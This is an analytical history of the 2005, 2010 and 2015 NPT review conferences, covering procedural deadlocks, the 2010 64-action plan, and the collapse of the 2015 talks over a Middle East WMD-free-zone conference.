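The committee's Swedish chair, Elisabet Borsiin-Bonnier, dropped the text on withdrawal to save the rest of the report. She was about to gavel the report through when the United States objected and blocked all of it. Potter, a delegate at the conference, thought this was most likely a mistake by the senior American official in the room, and it surprised some of the other nuclear-weapon states. Among the proposals lost was one by Kyrgyzstan and Norway to reduce civilian use of highly enriched uranium, the material a terrorist group could most easily turn into a crude bomb. The United States had contributed to that proposal. Only Egypt had spoken against it, which Potter attributed to a dispute with one of the sponsors.

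### The British objection and the technical report

The Drafting Committee now had no agreed substance to edit, so it set out to write a plain account of the proceedings. Even this led to a dispute over the asterisk. The UN secretariat had printed the president's statement and the Non-Aligned Movement's statement side by side, as the two understandings on which the conference had adopted its agenda. The British ambassador, John Freeman, objected that the asterisk referred only to the president's statement.

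Britain coordinated the Western group and had reportedly given its members that narrower explanation at the time. Several Western diplomats were surprised and angry, and said informally that the secretariat was right. Freeman's reading has some support, however. Arms Control Today, in a report on the agenda published before the conference ended, said that the asterisk linked the president's statement to item 16 and that the movement's statement came immediately afterwards. After a long argument, the delegates removed the Malaysian text and kept the president's sentence. The final report therefore contained the promise to consider "the decisions and the resolution", but not the passage that tied those words to the year 2000.

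The five nuclear-weapon states had issued a joint statement in 2000 but could not agree on another in 2005. France led the attempt, and by the last week only a few disputed points remained. Russia wanted a passage supporting the test ban, the United States refused, and the five gave up.

Duarte tried a short declaration that the conference could adopt without discussion, but early reactions persuaded him that this was hopeless. He decided against a statement in his own name, which would have committed only him. He also ruled out adopting a text by "consensus minus one", because he thought it would do more to divide the parties than to move them. Johnson heard that Duarte wanted to close the conference a day early and that others talked him out of it because of how it would look. The conference ended on the afternoon of Friday 27 May.

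### Who was to blame

Within weeks the main protagonists, the United States and Egypt, were blaming each other. Stephen Rademaker, who had led the American delegation, told a congressional subcommittee on 9 June that "Egypt was second to none in creating obstacles". Egypt's ambassador to the UN, Maged Abdelaziz, told Arms Control Today that he blamed governments that ignored past agreements and avoided new disarmament measures. He said Egypt had been protecting the "balance of commitments" in the treaty.

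The chronology supports part of each case. Egypt turned down two formulas in a row, including a compromise that Washington had already accepted, and the conference lost its first week of committee work as a result. The United States was mostly responsible for the loss of the second week, because it objected to a mention of security assurances. The quarrel began in 2004, when the United States refused a reference to a document it had helped to adopt. If it had accepted the list of dates then, the parties would probably have arrived in New York with an agenda.

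Johnson put most of the blame on Washington for this reason. She thought the United States and Iran were protecting their own nuclear options, while Egypt was trying to protect the treaty with clumsy tactics. Joseph Cirincione of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, also blamed the United States most. In *Failure in New York* (Cirincione, 2005) he argued that its two aims, blocking any new call for disarmament and putting pressure on Iran and North Korea, had worked against each other. Because it would not discuss what other governments cared about, its own proposals on withdrawal made no progress. He found Egypt's conduct "inexplicably counterproductive".

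Potter was harsher on Egypt, which he described as obstructing compromise on procedure and substance for four weeks, often abrasively and at times alone. Delegates speculated to him about several reasons, including anger over the unfulfilled Middle East resolution, hopes for a seat on an enlarged Security Council, and a wish to look tough to voters at home. Neither he nor Johnson could prove what Cairo wanted, so Johnson's distinction between good and bad motives is less well supported than her account of who did what and when.

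Governments that wanted no result could use procedural disputes to get their way, because a conference with a fixed closing date can fail through delay alone. Prolonging an argument about the agenda is also easier to defend than publicly rejecting a finished text on the last day, since a delegation can say it is only being careful, and by the end most people have forgotten who started the argument. After 2004 the United States kept a fairly low profile and, as Johnson put it, watched others slip on its "banana skin". Iran had even more to gain from the delay. During the three weeks of deadlock its diplomats sometimes played the part of moderate go-betweens, and the conference never got as far as criticising its enrichment programme.

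Johnson also blamed Duarte. She thought he could have tested Egypt's amendment in open session, or salvaged separate decisions on single subjects, as the parties had done in 1995. Duarte replied that a president cannot impose solutions on governments that do not want them, and that the fault lay in how states "deliberately manipulate procedures". He is more convincing on separate decisions. In 1995 the five nuclear-weapon states badly wanted the treaty extended and were willing to make concessions for it, whereas in 2005 they needed nothing from the conference. American officials had said beforehand that they would not judge it by whether it produced a final document. Johnson's point about the amendment is stronger, since an open discussion would at least have shown who objected to what.

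Potter doubted that the conference failed because it ran out of time. He thought the divisions between and inside the political groups were so deep that even four full weeks of debate would not have produced consensus on any significant issue. Several diplomats told Arms Control Today the same. The best evidence for this view is that the five nuclear-weapon states failed to agree on a joint statement. They had several months to write it and the agenda dispute did not hold them up, but they could not agree about the test ban. On disarmament, the United States wanted to delete nearly everything, and two more weeks would hardly have changed that.

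The delay did matter for narrower subjects. Potter thought the parties had enough common ground to make progress on keeping nuclear material from terrorists, and the proposal on highly enriched uranium had one known opponent. With more time, the committees might have agreed on a few such texts. It is doubtful that all the parties would then have adopted them without a bargain on disarmament, because Egypt had told the conference that progress on the thirteen steps should determine whether states accepted any further obligations.

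By the last week, key members of the Non-Aligned Movement were making it known that they preferred no agreement to a weak one that ignored or diluted the commitments of 2000. Their worry was reasonable, because a consensus document that left out the unequivocal undertaking to eliminate nuclear arsenals, or restated it in vaguer terms, would have given the five nuclear-weapon states a newer text to cite. Without a new document, the agreements of 1995 and 2000 remained the latest that all the parties had accepted, and Johnson concluded that they were still the benchmarks for measuring progress.

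One weakness of this argument is that the Bush administration had already stopped accepting some of the benchmarks, which were mainly meant to measure US conduct. Keeping the 2000 text intact preserved a claim that later conferences could press, but it did not make the administration honour it. It also worked against the interest that the states making the argument had in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003, and the other parties ended the 2005 conference without adopting any text about it.

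## How the 2010 conference agreed on an action plan

The eighth review conference opened in New York on 3 May 2010 and adopted its agenda the same day. Under item 16 the parties would review the treaty "taking into account" the decisions and resolution of 1995 and the Final Document of 2000. In 2004 the United States had refused to mention the 2000 document, and in 2005 Egypt had fought for the phrase "taking into account" but failed to get it. This time the preparatory committee had settled the wording a year in advance. On 28 May the parties adopted a plan of 64 actions, and no review conference since then has agreed on a final document.

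### Why governments wanted an agreement

The biggest change was in US policy. Barack Obama, who succeeded Bush in 2009, said in Prague that April that the United States would seek a world without nuclear weapons. Weeks before the conference he signed New START, a treaty with Russia on long-range weapons that would cut each side's warheads by 30 per cent, according to The Washington Diplomat's *Nuclear Non-Starter* (2010). His administration also said it would not launch a nuclear attack on non-nuclear-weapon states that complied with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, even if they used chemical or biological weapons, though it reserved the right to reconsider if biological weapons became more dangerous. On the conference's opening day it disclosed the number of US warheads, 5,113, for the first time.

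These moves gave other governments a reason to bargain that they had lacked in 2005, but *The 2010 NPT Review Conference* (Potter, Lewis and colleagues, 2010) shows that the old quarrel continued. The US Senate had still not approved the test ban, and talks on a fissile material cut-off had not begun. Most of the American initiatives came in the last few months before the conference, so the Non-Aligned Movement had little time to decide what it would give in return. The other nuclear-weapon states, except perhaps Britain, did not seem to share Obama's enthusiasm.

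Governments also remembered the failure of 2005. At the closing session, Egypt's delegate said on behalf of the Non-Aligned Movement that failure had never been an option, according to the United Nations' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Adopts Outcome Document at Last Moment* (2010). Before the conference, however, American officials had indicated that they could accept an outcome without consensus if a large majority supported an action plan and Iran was isolated.

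The parties settled procedure in days rather than weeks. Iran objected to a subsidiary body devoted to withdrawal from the treaty, so the parties widened that body's mandate to meet the objection. They had set up all three subsidiary bodies by the third day, whereas in 2005 that had taken until 18 May.

### A review that nobody had to accept

The conference president, Libran Cabactulan of the Philippines, moved the hardest bargaining into a Focus Group, usually of 16 states and sometimes as many as 24. He asked Steffen Kongstad of Norway, who had moderated the private talks in 2000, to run it. All five nuclear-weapon states took part, as did Egypt, Iran, Cuba, Brazil and South Africa, so the governments most likely to object helped to write the text. Germany and Japan, which had resented their exclusion in 2000, also took part. Most delegates could not see the group's talks, so Potter and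 colleagues warn against reading too much into the final consensus. They say many non-aligned states may have accepted a weak disarmament text only because Egypt had won a deal on the Middle East.

On the evening of 27 May Cabactulan circulated his final text, called it "the best we can do" and allowed no more changes. The first part reviews the previous five years in 121 paragraphs, and a footnote on its opening page makes it "the responsibility of the President". The second part contains conclusions and recommendations for the next five years. According to the last paragraph of the 2010 NPT Review Conference's final document, the parties decided "to take note of" the review, which means acknowledging it without endorsing it, and "to adopt" the conclusions. Only the second part was therefore adopted by consensus, although *NPT RevCon ends with a consensus Final Document* (Godsberg, 2010)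 describes the whole document that way.

The split helped because governments find it harder to agree about the past than about the future. An agreed review has to record who kept their promises, and opponents can quote any criticism that a government accepts of its own conduct. Cabactulan could instead write that "many" or "numerous" states held a view, as the drafters of the 1985 document had done, so governments that disagreed did not have to fight over the sentence. For example, he wrote that numerous states thought nuclear suppliers could ask for their equipment back if a buyer left the treaty, although the parties could not agree on any action about withdrawal.

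Potter and colleagues thought the method worked well and might be worth repeating. Cuba told the closing session that it should not become a precedent, because the review contained the president's ideas, not the parties'. Cuba had a point, since the parties had met to review the treaty and left without agreeing on whether the five nuclear-weapon states had carried out the thirteen steps of 2000.

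The adopted part still included some judgements about the past. In it the parties regretted that "little progress" had been made on the 1995 Middle East resolution. They also reaffirmed the "continued validity" of the thirteen steps, which settled the main dispute of 2005, at least on paper.

### What the 64 actions cover

Actions 1 to 22 are about disarmament, 23 to 46 about non-proliferation and 47 to 64 about the peaceful uses of nuclear energy.

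The disarmament actions commit the five nuclear-weapon states to further efforts to reduce and eventually eliminate all types of nuclear weapons. Russia and the United States commit to seek the early entry into force of New START. The five also undertake to ratify the test-ban treaty. By then, 35 of the 44 states whose ratification it needs to enter into force had ratified it, two more than in 2005. Three actions call for the Conference on Disarmament to start work on nuclear disarmament, on security assurances and on a treaty to end the production of material for nuclear weapons.

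The non-proliferation actions deal mostly with IAEA safeguards, export controls and the protection of nuclear material. Western states wanted the parties to recognise the Additional Protocol, which allows wider inspections, as the standard for checking compliance. Volodymyr Yelchenko of Ukraine, who chaired the committee, included similar language in his draft. Egypt, Brazil and South Africa led the opposition because the draft tied the protocol, which is voluntary, to the treaty's binding duty to accept safeguards. The parties eventually encouraged states to bring protocols into force.

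The actions on peaceful uses mainly support the IAEA's technical help to developing countries, including a drive to raise 100 million dollars in extra contributions over five years. They also encourage states to reduce civilian use of highly enriched uranium "on a voluntary basis" and where technically and economically feasible. Kyrgyzstan and Norway had made a proposal on this material at the 2005 conference, which did not adopt it.

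The action plan's wording is firmest on disarmament. In ten of the 22 disarmament actions, states commit or undertake to do something, and in seven the parties only encourage them to act. The 24 actions on non-proliferation mostly call on, urge or encourage governments, and none contains a new commitment. Christopher Ford, a former Bush administration official, complained on his website, New Paradigms Forum, that the United States seemed to have gained "very little, if anything, in return" for its position on disarmament. The wording on non-proliferation supports his complaint, but the five nuclear-weapon states had also removed a good deal from the disarmament section before agreeing to it.

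### The dates that disappeared

Alexander Marschik of Austria chaired the subsidiary body on disarmament. An early draft from his group proposed a world conference in 2014 to begin talks on eliminating nuclear weapons "within a specified timeframe". Egypt, for the Non-Aligned Movement, wanted a world free of nuclear weapons by 2025. The United States, France and Russia opposed any explicit timetable, and Britain joined them in the last week, after its new government sent instructions. China was more sympathetic to the non-aligned proposals.

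In the final days, delegates tried a softer sentence saying that states would pursue the last phase of disarmament within a legal framework "with specified timelines". The president's review included an altered version, presented as something that "a majority of States parties believe". In the adopted part, the parties only noted UN Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon's proposal to consider negotiations on a nuclear weapons convention, a treaty banning the weapons altogether.

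Other proposals went the same way. The table follows the account by Potter and colleagues and the text of the final document.

| Subject | What states or early drafts proposed | Who resisted | What the parties adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material for weapons | All five to halt production until there is a treaty | China | No action |
| Openness about arsenals | Regular reports by the five on weapons and material | Mainly China | Encouragement to agree on a standard form for voluntary information |
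| Tactical weapons | US–Russian talks on reducing and eliminating them | Russia and the United States | A call to address all nuclear weapons "regardless of their type or their location" |
| New weapons | A moratorium on upgrades and new types | Most of the five | Recognition that other states have a legitimate interest in limits |
| Deadlock at the Conference on Disarmament | The UN General Assembly to consider other routes if there was no progress by the end of the 2011 session | Russia, France and most of the Non-Aligned Movement | An invitation to the Secretary-General to hold a high-level meeting in September 2010 |

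The parties also dropped the only timeframe in the thirteen steps, the five-year target for concluding the cut-off negotiations. They agreed only that the talks should begin "immediately".

The five nuclear-weapon states accepted a date for reporting. In Action 5 they committed to speed up progress on the disarmament steps agreed in 2000. The parties gave them seven subjects to work on, including the size of the global stockpile, the role of nuclear weapons in military doctrine, the readiness of weapons for use, and openness. They called on the five to report to the preparatory committee in 2014 and agreed that the 2015 conference would "take stock and consider the next steps". Non-nuclear states could therefore check whether the reports arrived, but they had no agreed number of warheads to compare them with, and China had never published the size of its arsenal.

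### The mandate for a Middle East conference

Egypt had unusual bargaining power in 2010 because it chaired both the Non-Aligned Movement and the New Agenda Coalition and was a leading member of the Arab League. It wanted concrete steps to carry out the 1995 resolution, and proposed a conference in 2011 at which all the states of the region, including Israel and Iran, would start negotiating a zone free of weapons of mass destruction. The United States was willing to support a conference to discuss the zone but thought negotiations were premature.

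Alison Kelly of Ireland, who chaired the subsidiary body on regional issues, looked for a middle course. Her draft provided for an "initial conference" in 2012, convened by the UN Secretary-General and "leading to the establishment" of the zone. The parties changed this in the final version. They added the three sponsors of the 1995 resolution as conveners and removed the words "initial" and "leading to". They endorsed these steps:

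- **Conference.** The UN Secretary-General, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, in consultation with the states of the region, "will convene a conference in 2012". All states of the Middle East were to attend. Its subject was the creation of a Middle East zone without nuclear weapons or any other weapon of mass destruction, under arrangements "freely arrived at" by the region's own governments. The nuclear-weapon states were to give it their full support, and the 1995 resolution would be its terms of reference.
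- **Facilitator.** The same four conveners, again consulting the region, would appoint a facilitator to hold consultations, prepare the conference and help with any follow-on steps. The facilitator would report to the 2015 review conference and its preparatory meetings.
- **Host.** The conveners would also choose a host government.

The parties also asked the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to prepare background papers.

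The mandate left open whether governments would negotiate in 2012 or only talk. It also gave the conveners no instructions for what to do if a state refused to attend. This was a serious gap because Israel was not a party to the treaty and had not agreed to the mandate. A government that did not want to attend could point to the mandate's phrase "freely arrived at".

### Israel, Iran and Washington's reservations

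In the adopted part, the parties recalled that the 2000 conference had reaffirmed the importance of Israel joining the treaty and placing all its nuclear facilities under safeguards. They also named North Korea and urged it to give up its nuclear weapons. They did not name Iran, whose nuclear programme was the main non-proliferation dispute of the time, and referred to it only indirectly, in appeals to all states to comply with their obligations. Both Iran and the United States preferred to pursue that dispute elsewhere, and the Security Council adopted new sanctions against Iran on 9 June.

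In 2000 the United States accepted the language on Israel on condition that the document also named Iraq. In 2010 it accepted similar language without getting Iran named in exchange. It had also weakened its own position by insisting on the removal of a paragraph that called on India and Pakistan to join the treaty. As a result, Israel was the only one of the three non-members named in the part the conference adopted, although Cabactulan listed all three in his review.

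Delegates did not know until mid-morning on the last day whether Washington would agree. When it did, Egypt persuaded the non-aligned states to agree too, and Iran had to decide whether to block the text alone. Its delegate complained at the closing session that the five nuclear-weapon states' commitment to lower the readiness of their weapons had been "watered down", but he called the agreed measures a step forward and joined the consensus. Potter and colleagues think Iran was probably worried about how objecting would affect the vote on sanctions.

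The United States expressed reservations the same day. Ellen Tauscher, the under secretary of state who spoke for the United States at the close, said that her government "deeply regretted" the naming of Israel and that it had seriously jeopardised American efforts to create the conditions for a successful conference. Obama's national security adviser went further in a White House statement. In *Statement by the National Security Advisor, General James L. Jones*, Jones (2010) welcomed the agreement as a whole but deplored the decision to single out Israel. He said the conference would take place "if and when all countries feel confident that they can attend". He also said the United States would "not permit a conference or actions that could jeopardize Israel's national security", as quoted in UNIDIR's *US National Security Advisor issues a statement about the Middle East section*.

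Jones had in effect added a condition to the adopted text, under which the conveners "will convene" the conference in 2012. On his account, one of the four conveners would hold it back until Israel was willing to come. Potter and colleagues noticed that Egypt and other Arab states hardly protested, and inferred that they had either expected such statements or accepted them as part of the deal. Their muted reaction in the first weeks is weak evidence for that, and Lebanon had just told the closing session on behalf of the Arab states that they looked forward to the 2012 conference. In October 2011 the conveners named a Finnish diplomat as facilitator and Finland as host, but the conference did not take place in 2012.

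### How much of the plan the parties carried out

Austria's representative told the closing session that his country would use the plan as a scorecard for the next five years, but the plan is hard to score. In Action 19, for example, all states "agree on the importance" of cooperation on verifying disarmament, which a government could arguably fulfil by doing nothing further. A count of completed actions therefore depends on how the counter interprets words like "encourage" and "support", and a high total may come mostly from actions that required little. A single total for all 64 actions would also hide the differences between subjects. The few actions with countable results are a better test.

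Safeguards coverage grew after the 2010 conference. In 2010 the parties noted that 18 of them had no comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. Rauf reports from the 2015 conference papers that six more states had brought one into force by then. The number of states applying an Additional Protocol rose from 102 to 124 over the same period. The plan probably did not cause this growth. About eight states a year adopted a protocol between 1997 and 2010, compared with about four a year between 2010 and 2015, though the remaining states may have been harder to persuade.

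Russia and the United States had committed to seek New START's entry into force, and it took effect in 2011, but they had signed it before the conference began. The five nuclear-weapon states also submitted their reports in 2014. Actions that required new decisions from reluctant governments did much worse. The United States and China did not ratify the test ban, and the Conference on Disarmament did not begin negotiating a fissile material cut-off treaty. In 2015 the conference president's draft document again included a call for those negotiations to begin immediately.

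Rauf noted after the 2015 conference that the 64 actions were still the latest measures all the parties had agreed on. The 2022 and 2026 conferences did not replace them.

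## Why the 2015 conference broke down over the Middle East zone

The Middle East conference planned for 2012 still had not met when the parties returned to New York on 27 April 2015. They spent most of the next four weeks arguing about disarmament, while talks on a new date for the Middle East conference continued privately. On 22 May the United States, Britain and Canada rejected the result of those talks, and the ninth review conference ended without a final document. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Dominated by Nuclear Disarmament Debates, the NPT Review Conference Fails* (2015) reports that the American objection surprised some delegations because they had heard so little about the negotiations.

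### Why the conference planned for 2012 never met

The conveners appointed the Finnish diplomat Jaakko Laajava as facilitator in October 2011. He had to persuade the members of the Arab League, Iran and Israel to accept an invitation, an agenda and a set of rules. In March 2012 the Arab states committed to attending the conference on the zone, and Laajava told the League that neither Israel nor Iran had announced whether it would come. These details come from a chronology in the Arab Group's *Implementation of the 1995 resolution and 2010 outcome on the Middle East* (2015), which is one side's record. According to the same chronology, the Arab states held back a resolution on Israel's nuclear capabilities at the IAEA in 2011 and 2012 to give the conference a chance.

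The governments disagreed about what the conference was for. The Arab states wanted it to deal with the zone, on the terms of the 1995 resolution. Israel wanted any talks on the zone to be part of a wider discussion of regional security that included conventional weapons (*Nonproliferation treaty talks end in acrimony*, Physics Today, 2015). Israel has traditionally held that arms control of this kind can proceed only after the region becomes safer, so the zone would come at the end of a long process. The Arab states wanted to begin with it.

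They also disagreed about who should run it. In November 2012 a committee of senior Arab officials told Laajava that the United Nations should send the invitations, chair the meetings and direct the secretariat. The committee also wanted the conference to end with specific obligations and a timetable, and Palestine to take part as a full state. On 23 November the conveners postponed the conference without setting a new date. The Arab states complained that nobody had consulted them.

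Earlier that month Laajava had proposed group consultations among all the states of the region instead of separate talks with each. In January 2013 the Arab foreign ministers set three conditions for joining them: a fixed date for the conference, a UN role with a specific agenda, and the exclusion of any state that had not formally agreed to attend. A month later their officials concluded that his proposal met none of the three. Israel and Iran stayed away from a meeting in Vienna that August. Eleven Arab states joined a first round of consultations at Glion in Switzerland in October 2013, and sixteen attended each of the next four, the last in Geneva in June 2014. Israel also took part in these consultations. In November 2014 Laajava's office produced a draft agenda, a draft final document and draft rules, which the Arab officials amended to match a position they had set out in 2013. Laajava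 proposed more meetings, but no sixth round took place.

The conveners differed over how much agreement they needed before holding the zone conference. At the opening of the review conference, the United States said it was "firmly committed" to the meeting, provided that all the regional states agreed on the terms, according to UNIDIR's *2015 NPT RevCon ends without consensus final document*. Any of those states could therefore delay the meeting indefinitely by not agreeing to an agenda. Egypt concluded that only a deadline would help. *Mideast Zone Plan Stymies NPT Meeting* (Davenport, 2015) reports that on 4 May 2015 its assistant foreign minister, Hisham Badr, said Laajava's mandate as facilitator "has elapsed". Tariq Rauf, who reported on the review conference for SIPRI (2015), a Stockholm peace research institute, thought that all sides had abandoned Laajava despite his efforts. The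 chronology partly supports this view, since the Arab conditions and the absences of Israel and Iran both delayed Laajava's work.

### Three proposals for a new date

The Arab Group submitted its plan five days before the review conference opened. Under the plan, the UN Secretary-General would convene a conference within 180 days of the adoption of the final document, without the United States, Britain and Russia as conveners. Two working groups would meet every year, one on the zone's boundaries and prohibitions and the other on verification, until the participating states had a treaty. The three former conveners would have to support the process and report on what they had done. Rauf observed that this put the whole burden on the Secretary-General. The United States and Britain opposed the plan, and negotiations moved to the sidelines.

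On 14 May Russia offered a compromise, which Rauf says drew mainly on Egyptian ideas. The Russian Federation's *Conference on the establishment of a Middle East zone free of nuclear* (2015) kept the Secretary-General as sole convener but gave the region until 1 March 2016 and added a period of direct consultations, in which the region's governments would agree on an agenda and a final document in advance. All substantive decisions would require consensus. The conference president, Taous Feroukhi of Algeria, based the Middle East section of her draft on this paper. The table compares the three versions.

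| | Arab plan, 22 April | Russian paper, 14 May | President's draft, 22 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest date | 180 days after adoption, so mid-November 2015 | 1 March 2016 | 1 March 2016 |
| Convener | Secretary-General | Secretary-General | Secretary-General |
| Role of the United States, Britain and Russia | Support the process and report on it | Help with consultations and preparations | Help with consultations and preparations |
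| What the region should settle first | Nothing | Agenda and final document | Agenda |
| If the region cannot settle it | Does not arise | Invitations go out anyway after 15 January 2016 | No separate rule, but the date stands |
| Postponement | None, or at most 90 days if the participants choose it | None | None; all parties are to ensure this |
| Decisions | No rule | Consensus | Consensus of the states of the region |

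The most important provision was paragraph 8 of the Russian paper. If the region's states had not reached consensus by 15 January 2016, the Secretary-General would invite all of them to a conference no later than 1 March. The paragraph ended: "In any case, the conference cannot be postponed." Governments that disliked the agenda could keep negotiating until the opening day, but they could no longer prevent the meeting by refusing to agree.

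The chair of the subsidiary body on regional issues kept a version of this clause in a draft of 20 May. The draft brought the conference on the zone forward to 15 December 2015 and required the Secretary-General to consult the United States, Britain and Russia before sending invitations. Rauf (2015) reproduced the draft in one of the daily reports in *2015 Review Conference of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*. He had heard that a senior official had flown to Tel Aviv to discuss the proposals.

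Feroukhi left the clause out. Paragraph 169 of the 2015 NPT Review Conference's *Working paper of the President on the Final Document* (2015) called for the Secretary-General to appoint a special representative by 1 July 2015 and for the region's governments to seek consensus on an agenda. The Secretary-General would convene the conference within 45 days of their agreeing on one. The draft didn't specify what would happen if they failed to agree, but it entrusted him with convening the conference by 1 March 2016 and committed all parties to ensuring that nobody postponed it. Together, these two provisions had much the same effect as Russia's paragraph 8. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies also understood the draft to mean that the conference would probably go ahead without an agreed agenda.

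The president's draft also said that all states of the Middle East "will be invited" to the conference, whereas the 2010 agreement and the draft of 20 May had called for a conference "to be attended by" them. The European Leadership Network (2015), a security think tank, pointed out that the new wording left open whether the conference could meet without Israel. A footnote defined the states of the region as the Arab League's members, Iran and Israel, so on a literal reading every decision needed Israel's agreement. But if Israel had stayed away, it could not have objected, and the others could have claimed a consensus without it.

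### The last day

Feroukhi told delegates on Thursday 21 May that they would receive the complete draft at 10 p.m. Rauf reported that night that many waited at the UN and still did not have it at midnight. It reached them at about two in the morning on the closing day, although the rules called for documents to be available 24 hours before the conference considered them. Feroukhi presented its 184 paragraphs as her best effort, to accept or reject without changes. The late delivery left delegations only a few hours to consult their capitals about a text with a binding date for the Middle East.

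The final session opened late, at 6.15 p.m. Tunisia spoke first, for the Arab Group, and accepted the draft despite what it called some flaws. Rose Gottemoeller, the American under secretary of state for arms control, then said that the United States could not accept it. She would have endorsed everything else, but the Middle East section was "incompatible with our long-standing policies" (Kimball and Reif, 2015, *NPT Conference Fails to Reach Consensus*). She objected to the "arbitrary deadline" and to conditions she called unworkable, and insisted that the initiative for a zone had to come from all the countries of the region. She blamed Egypt in particular for refusing to compromise.

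Britain's delegate said the terms for the Middle East conference were the stumbling block, "this issue and this issue alone" (Wan 2015, *Why the 2015 NPT Review Conference Fell Apart*). Canada argued that the conference had to address the concerns of every country in the region, including Israel, and that the draft would "impose" an outcome on all of them. Canada had no nuclear weapons to protect and no responsibility for the 1995 resolution, so its objection rested entirely on how the text treated Israel and its neighbours.

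The United States also had a practical reason for its position, which Gottemoeller did not stress. As one of the four conveners under the 2010 mandate, it had been able to delay the conference until Israel was willing to attend. Under the 2015 draft, the Secretary-General alone would have convened the conference, and the United States would have had no control over the date and no formal say over the agenda. The European Leadership Network argued that the United States would still have been blamed if Israel did not attend, and would have had only nine months to persuade it to come.

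Iran, speaking for the Non-Aligned Movement, asked for a break, and the session stopped for an hour, but nobody changed position. When it resumed, Iran's delegate said that the movement would have joined a consensus despite its many reservations. He found it surprising that two of the treaty's depositaries would waste such an opportunity "simply to protect a single non-signatory", according to the United Nations' *Consensus Eludes Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference as Positions Harden* (2015). Russia and China had also been ready to accept the draft. Badr denied that Egypt had been inflexible and said that the world was witnessing "the fallacy of the 1995 process", meaning the bargain that had made the treaty permanent. An Egyptian official told Davenport the next day that Israel would keep refusing to compromise on the agenda and that "without deadlines, no progress will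 be made".

The conference then adopted a procedural report recording that it had been unable to adopt the draft. The United States added that the 2010 mandate had expired, so the parties no longer had an agreed plan for a Middle East conference. Supporters of the zone later took the idea to the UN General Assembly.

### Who had the better argument about consensus

Gottemoeller accused the draft's supporters of abandoning "the principles of consensus and equality". Rauf answered in June that the draft required the region's states to agree on the agenda by consensus. He also cited a precedent for opening a meeting without an agreed agenda: in 2007 the treaty's own preparatory committee had met on the scheduled date and negotiated its agenda in informal sessions. He concluded that the states that had rejected the text were responsible for the failure.

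Rauf was right about the text, which would have let Israel block any substantive decision if it attended. The three objecting governments did not explain how the conference could impose anything on Israel despite that. His 2007 precedent is weaker, because the governments at that meeting were parties to the treaty, had agreed to meet every year and had long done so. Israel had not agreed to meet at all, and it had never accepted the 1995 resolution that would have served as the conference's terms of reference.

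Egypt accepted that Israel had to consent to anything the conference decided, while the United States held that Israel also had to consent to the conference taking place. Each side had good reason to fear the other's rule. If a meeting needs everyone's consent, any invited government can easily prevent it, as the years after 2010 had shown. If it doesn't, Israel, the region's only presumed nuclear-armed state, might not attend, and a conference without Israel could do little except criticise it.

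Israel attended the review conference as an observer and submitted a paper on its view of a regional dialogue. The draft set a date for a meeting about Israel's weapons and called on it to join the treaty, but Israel had no right to block consensus, so only an objection by a friendly party could stop the text. The day after the conference closed, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu thanked the United States for keeping its commitment to prevent a text that would "single out Israel", and he also telephoned Canada's prime minister, Stephen Harper. South Africa's delegate thought it strange that a state outside the treaty should expect the parties to follow rules it refused to accept.

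Her complaint has some force, because Israel had taken on none of the treaty's duties yet gained, through its allies, as much influence over the result as any member. But the parties were planning a process that needed Israel's cooperation, and they had no way to compel it. The US objection in May 2015 may have spared them a March 2016 conference that Israel would have ignored. It also left the Arab states without the one concrete thing they had received in return for accepting a permanent treaty.

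### The statement on humanitarian consequences

During these talks, most delegations focused on the pace of disarmament. Since 2010 a group of non-nuclear-weapon states had shifted the argument from numbers of warheads to what the weapons do to people. Governments met in Oslo in March 2013, in Nayarit in Mexico in February 2014 and in Vienna that December to hear evidence on the effects of a nuclear explosion and the risk of an accidental one. On the second day of the review conference Austria's foreign minister, Sebastian Kurz, read a statement on behalf of 159 of the treaty's 191 parties, declaring that the effects of a detonation, "whether by accident, miscalculation or design", could not be adequately addressed.

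The supporters argued that if no government could cope with the consequences, then disarmament was too slow and the law was incomplete. The treaty requires negotiations on "effective measures" towards disarmament, but it does not prohibit the five nuclear-weapon states from having the weapons in the meantime. Austria called this a legal gap and invited other states to sign a pledge to fill it, which 107 had done by the end of the conference. The New Agenda Coalition set out four ways of filling it: a comprehensive convention on nuclear weapons, a shorter treaty banning them, a framework of linked agreements, or a mixture.

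The Non-Aligned Movement proposed eliminating all nuclear weapons in three phases, ending in 2020, 2025 and 2030. A five-yearly review could have judged this plan by checking whether each phase was complete.

All five nuclear-weapon states refused both the new treaty and the timetable. They favoured a step-by-step approach, in which each reduction depends on the state of international security. France was the most outspoken critic of the humanitarian argument. Its ambassador, Jean-Hugues Simon-Michel, told the conference on 11 May that others were exaggerating the risk of accidents and that nobody had discovered anything new about the effects of nuclear weapons for decades. According to SIPRI, the five criticised the revised draft from the disarmament committee's subsidiary body less sharply, but were still uncomfortable with its benchmarks, timelines and humanitarian language.

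A large majority of states wanted faster disarmament, but the five nuclear-weapon states had some support in resisting it. Australia read out a more cautious humanitarian statement for 26 states, and about thirty non-nuclear-weapon states that relied on American nuclear protection, among them Japan and NATO members, also resisted calls to speed up disarmament.

Russia and the United States, which held most of the world's nuclear weapons, were also at a standstill over further cuts. The American government repeated its offer to cut deployed long-range warheads by up to a third below the New START limit. Russia replied that it had already reduced its arsenal to a minimum and that American missile defences stood in the way of further cuts. A benchmark for the next five years would have had to name steps that the two governments expected to take, and in 2015 there were very few.

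### What remained of the benchmarks

By the last week the disarmament committee was deadlocked, and Feroukhi moved the bargaining to private talks outside the UN with about twenty delegations, including Egypt, Iran, Austria, South Africa and all five nuclear-weapon states. These talks also failed to produce agreement, and two days before the conference ended she reported wide gaps on disarmament measures, humanitarian language and reporting by the nuclear-weapon states. Alexander Kmentt, who directed disarmament policy at Austria's foreign ministry, complained on 18 May that successive drafts were getting weaker although an overwhelming majority wanted a stronger text.

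The drafters cut even small points. Japan had proposed inviting world leaders and young people to Hiroshima and Nagasaki. After China objected, the drafters replaced this with a general reference to sharing the experiences of affected people, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *NPT final document is diluted, adoption is uncertain* (2015).

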